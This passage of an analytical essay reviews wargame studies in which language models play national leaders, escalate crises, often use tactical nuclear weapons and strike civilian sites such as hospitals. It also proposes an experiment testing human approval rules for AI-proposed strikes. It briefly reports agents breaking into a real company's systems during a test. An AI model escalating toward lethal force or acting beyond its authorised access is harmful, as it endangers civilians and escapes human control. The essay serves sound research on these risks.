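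The danger of escalation is greatest if both sides automate retaliation. Feaver and Geers compare nuclear pre-delegation to the interlocking mobilisations of the First World War, in which one country's preparations set off another's. They also point out that a state has to spy on a network before it can attack it, so a victim must treat an intrusion at a sensitive military site as a possible step towards war. An automated system could therefore respond to spying with a counterattack, and the intruder's software could retaliate before any government had consulted its allies or its own leaders about whether to fight.

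Automated defence does not require automated retaliation. Defenders can usually block malicious code without knowing who sent it, but striking back at the right target takes an investigation. Several governments normally have time to discuss retaliation. Iran may have waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked its nuclear programme.

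## What do wargames show about AI systems and escalation?

There have been few crises to learn from, and hardly any of them involved AI. Wargames let researchers run an invented crisis many times. Players act as governments or commanders, choose their moves and see how the other side responds. Some researchers have given human players autonomous weapons to command, and others have let language models play the governments.

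### Autonomous forces under human players

RAND, an American research institute, published a game of the first kind in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It imagined a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. Fukuda (2020), writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, describes the main moves:

1. Japan and the United States held an exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
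2. A Chinese AI system told a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
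6. China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. It also thought escalation was less likely when humans make the decisions and machines do the fighting. The American and Japanese side was closer to this approach, while China relied more on machines to decide and humans to fight. But the American and Japanese side was the first to kill anyone. Fukuda attributes this to the confusing behaviour of China's AI and to how easily players attacked uncrewed machines. Both explanations are plausible, but one game can't show whether these factors or the players' own habits were responsible.

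Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. A commander who increases autonomy to look determined is delegating authority in advance, whether or not the machine's judgement is good enough. Japan and the United States fought together, but Fukuda describes no rule requiring both to approve an attack.

### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes wargames in which language models played eight invented nations. The models chose actions from a fixed list, and the researchers scored how far they escalated over time. According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five models tested escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons.

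The same year, Lamparth and colleagues put teams drawn from 107 national security experts into a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had models simulate the teams' responses. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) say only that the models can be more aggressive, and add that their answers shift when the scenario changes.

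The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern older models, such as Llama-2 Chat and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Payne, of King's College London, tested newer ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

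| Share of its games in which the model reached this level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons, or worse | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack, or worse | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the wargames, according to King's College London. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

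GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of its games without one. The deadlines limited the time to win the crisis, not the time to think, so the results are weak evidence of how an officer would decide with ninety seconds to approve a strike.

GPT-5.2's 14% in the bottom row reflects two games that reached all-out war through simulated accidents. Payne's rules gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the model that made the move was told that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

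These accidents are the part of Payne's experiment most relevant to authorisation. If an order becomes more severe between the leader and the launcher, a second person might catch the error by checking with the leader. The game had no such person, so the harsher order took effect at once. But a second person who only confirmed the leader's original orders would still have let a nuclear campaign go ahead.

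### Why newer studies disagree

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country the model advised and the framing of the crisis. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers but threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22%.

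Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 moves by the two sides together. If each move had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

1 − 0.98³¹ = 47%

That is still only half of Payne's figure, so the set-up must also matter. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never chose to use nuclear weapons when it answered a single question about a crisis, but it always did when it played against an opponent as a deadline approached.

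League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that AI models may escalate because of the goals researchers give them. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The players avoided war, and did so again when one country, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

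They ran each version only a few times and say this cannot settle the matter. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which could explain why the players found more ways out of escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead prefer the explanation that models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, most of which concerns threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private.

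Both explanations could be right. GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the two studies, which supports League and Dawson's explanation because its training was presumably the same in both. But goals cannot explain all the differences, since Payne's three models played under the same rules and still behaved differently. If goals matter this much, whoever writes an agent's objective may influence escalation more than the officer who approves its final proposal.

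Neither follow-up repeats the 2024 games with newer models, so neither shows whether models have become more or less aggressive since then.

### The same question, different answers

Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same escalation prompt. Across five runs, a model's answers all agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

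Two officers from allied countries who put the same question to the same model may get different answers, and might think they have two independent opinions. Comparing the answers would filter out some random errors but not a shared bias. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, where weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong weight.

The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% of answers for the United States included a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies rather than bias. Language can matter too. Touchent, whom Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. An American and a Japanese officer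 could therefore receive conflicting advice from the same product.

### Which targets models choose

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the 2024 simulation to test whether models attack barracks or hospitals, which a measure of escalation does not show. He ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, ten in each of three settings: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, one model played six nations for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per nation each turn from a list of 30.

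The list included strikes on five civilian sites, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and on five sites with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge and a power station. Drinkall gave each of these ten strikes an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. These range from 5 for the bridge to 221 for a residential city.

All three models attacked civilian sites. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. A simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so these attacks were a small share of the models' actions. But the models accepted more expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use site as the crises went on, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

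Nobody in the simulation had to approve a strike. American forces have used expected civilian deaths to decide how senior the approver must be. Drinkall cites a report that the threshold for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was 35 expected civilian deaths, above which approval could go as high as the secretary of defense. All five of his civilian sites are above that threshold (the lowest is 64), and all five dual-use sites are below it (the highest is 30). Under the same rule, every attack on a civilian site would have needed more senior approval than any attack on a dual-use site, such as a power station or port.

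The benchmark can detect a model that will knowingly attack a hospital, because the target is labelled as a hospital in the list of actions, but it can't detect a mistake like the one at Minab, where the target's description was wrong. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave, though he thinks it plausible that some of the same risks would survive retraining.

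### Does a game resemble command?

Panda and Reddie object to treating games between models as evidence about war. They see wargames as a way to study how people think under pressure, so they think a game without people provides evidence only about the models. They report that Payne accepts this limit. League and Dawson reply that humans and AI will probably make future decisions together, so researchers need to study how the AI behaves too. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly predicts that AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation.

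Both positions give a reason to study how a person decides what to do with a model's advice. The games between models include no such person. Rautenbach, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, is most concerned about the human side, including the complacency that decision-support software can encourage.

A model may also continue a crisis as if it were a story, using an ending from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. Models given only the names "State Alpha" and "State Beta" might similarly reproduce the plots of strategy books. Jensen and colleagues used real countries, and a quarter of the answers for China in a sample they reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But using real names does not prove that a model would give the same answer if it were advising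 a real government.

This objection makes the games less useful as predictions, but it provides little reassurance about safety, because agents can do real harm during a test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a real company, were taking a test at the time.

Researchers' choices about prompts and rules can also produce the escalation they find. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of each scenario, because he wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, but he replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Jensen and colleagues tested their format by letting models answer "None of the above", which the models did in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The researchers could match most of the alternatives that models proposed, across all topics, to an option on the original list. This is a fair defence of the format for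 comparing models, but a weaker one for studying alliances, because the original list had no option to consult an ally or ask for more information.

Human players escalate too. League and Dawson say that wargames give people a strong bias towards action that is absent in real crises. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by Emery (2021) that abstract, computer-assisted games are more likely to end in nuclear use because they hide the human consequences. A high rate of escalation by models therefore means little unless people have played the same game. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison. Jensen and colleagues recommend it for future work but did not make it themselves, because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need many of them.

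### Who could have refused

| Study | Who or what decided | Scale | Separate approval of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Human players and their autonomous systems | One game | None described, though players chose how far machines could act alone |
| Rivera and colleagues | Models playing nations | Five models | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Teams of experts, and models simulating them | 107 experts | None described |
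| Drinkall | Models playing nations | 90 simulations | None |
| Payne | Models playing leaders | 21 games | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Models recommending an action | About 380,000 answers | None |
| League and Dawson | Models playing two states | Three versions, a few runs each | None described |

None of these studies varies how many people must approve an action or whether the approvers rely on the same information, so they do not test whether requiring several organisations to agree makes unintended escalation more or less likely. They show that some models will propose dangerous actions under some conditions, which is a reason to want a good check, but they provide no evidence about which check works.

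### A direct test

An experiment could answer part of that question by putting officers through the same crisis under different approval rules. An AI agent would propose a series of strikes, some of which the researchers know to be wrong. The researchers would assign teams to three conditions at random:

| Who must approve | Where the approvers' advice comes from |
|---|---|
| One officer | One AI tool |
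| Two officers from different states | The same tool, with the same data |
| Two officers from different states | Two tools, from different companies and with different data |

The tools should be equally accurate on average. Otherwise, officers with separate tools might do better because one tool was better. Both two-officer conditions should give the second state the same interests, such as protecting soldiers stationed near the target, so that any difference between those conditions would come from the tools.

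Researchers would record five things:

- wrongful strikes, meaning bad proposals that went ahead
- missed responses, meaning good proposals that the team refused or approved too late
- the delay before each decision
- pre-delegation, including which targets it covered and for how long
- unintended escalation, meaning force beyond the limit that the players had written down beforehand

Officers in a wargame should be free to pre-delegate, which means approving a whole class of targets at any time. This option is easy to overlook, but if the rules forced officers to consider every proposal, requiring two approvers might look safer than it would be in practice. Each state in the game should also write its own limits, so that researchers can tell intended escalation from unintended.

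The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one officer approves 10% of bad proposals and two who share a tool approve 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 550 bad proposals in each condition. If each team judged ten, that would mean 55 teams per condition and 275 officers in total. The number needed would be higher in practice, because decisions by the same team tend to be similar. An experiment of this size is still feasible, since 236 cadets took part in the West Point experiment on automation bias.

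The other side's behaviour is harder to design. A scripted opponent would respond in the same way to every team, which would make the conditions easy to compare. But it could not take advantage when two allies hesitated, as Serb forces did in Bosnia. Researchers could use a script first and then repeat the crisis with human opponents, who would know which approval rule they faced.

League and Dawson recommend starting with a few hundred runs of a single model to find out how goals and menus of actions affect escalation. Researchers could also test approval rules cheaply by having models play the approvers. That would help them find flaws in the scenario before recruiting officers, but it would not show how carefully a person checks a machine's proposal when another country's officer is supposed to be checking it too.
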